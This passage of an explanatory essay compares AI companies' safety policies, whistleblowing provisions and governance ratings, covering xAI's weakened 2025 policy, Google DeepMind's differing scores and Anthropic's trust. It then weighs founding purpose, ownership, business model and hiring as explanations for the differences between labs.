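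xAI's final safety policy, from August 2025, was also weaker than its February draft. The draft set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds when it came out in July. The final version dropped those thresholds. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, while the final version says only that xAI may do so.

The index gave xAI an F, which seems to fit the testimony better, but much of that grade also reflects disclosure. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy and didn't answer the 2026 survey, so the institute relied on what the company had said the previous winter. The panel also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI could probably improve its grade within a month by publishing a detailed reporting policy and completing the survey, without changing how its managers treat worried engineers.

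Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind a governance score of 12%, the lowest of the five labs they rated, yet the Future of Life Institute rated its whistleblowing policy almost as highly as Anthropic's. The ratings differ because they were based on different documents. Google had described the policy in its survey answers and code of conduct, but not in the safety framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

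Written promises have some value, especially now that California's SB 53 makes them binding on large developers. But the law also gives companies a reason to write "may" where they used to write "will", because a vague promise is harder to break. xAI and Google loosened their wording in 2025, though there is no good evidence that they did so for this reason.

### Possible reasons for the differences

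Anthropic and OpenAI both began with a stated purpose of making advanced AI safe, and they lead both ratings. This fits the idea that a company's founding purpose shapes its later rules, but former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so the two aren't independent examples. xAI also adopted a public purpose soon after it started, becoming a benefit corporation, a legal status similar to Anthropic's, in April 2023. It gave up that status about a year later. A founding purpose seems to help only if something stops later leaders from dropping it.

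Company size explains less of the difference in governance scores than one might expect. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Meta and Google all scored between 12% and 25%, even though they have lawyers, auditors and risk committees that a start-up lacks, which should make good governance rules easy to write. Scores varied much more among the companies that mainly develop AI, from 49% for Anthropic to 10% for Magic and 7% for Cohere. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the big companies may not have carried their existing practices over into their AI frameworks, or may not have described them there.

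The companies also differ in ownership, but it would be circular to use their ratings as evidence that unusual ownership produces better safety practice, because the ratings are partly based on ownership structure. Anthropic has a trust whose five members own no shares and can choose a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and SpaceX owns xAI. The index's governance section covers four things, one of which is legal structure, and Anthropic scored 75% on one criterion in the framework study because of its trust.

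What a company sells may affect how freely it makes promises. NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so a rule that delayed one of its own models would cost it relatively little. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading labs scored best on 16 of their 65 criteria. One of their explanations is that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. If so, a modest promise from a lab racing to release its next model could be worth more than an ambitious one from a company that will rarely have to keep it.

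Hiring is the explanation most closely connected to what engineers do, and neither rating measures it. Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from people already worried about AI, and some of those people refuse to work at OpenAI. Colleagues at the two companies could therefore expect different things of one another even if the companies had identical policies. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both, thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better but that neither company was acting responsibly. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that hiring can change what staff believe without changing what the company decides.

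There are too few companies to separate these explanations properly. Anthropic, for example, combines the founding purpose, the unusual ownership and the worried recruits. Changes within a single company are a little more informative. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index between the winter and summer editions, although its size, ownership and main business had hardly changed. It had published a fuller framework, and panel members noticed that it took advanced AI risks more seriously after a change of leadership. New laws in Europe and the United States were also pushing companies to publish such frameworks.

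The simplest reading is that executives at any kind of company have a good deal of freedom to decide what it promises. An engineer choosing between labs would learn more by asking future colleagues about the last time a safety concern delayed a launch, and what happened to the person who raised it.
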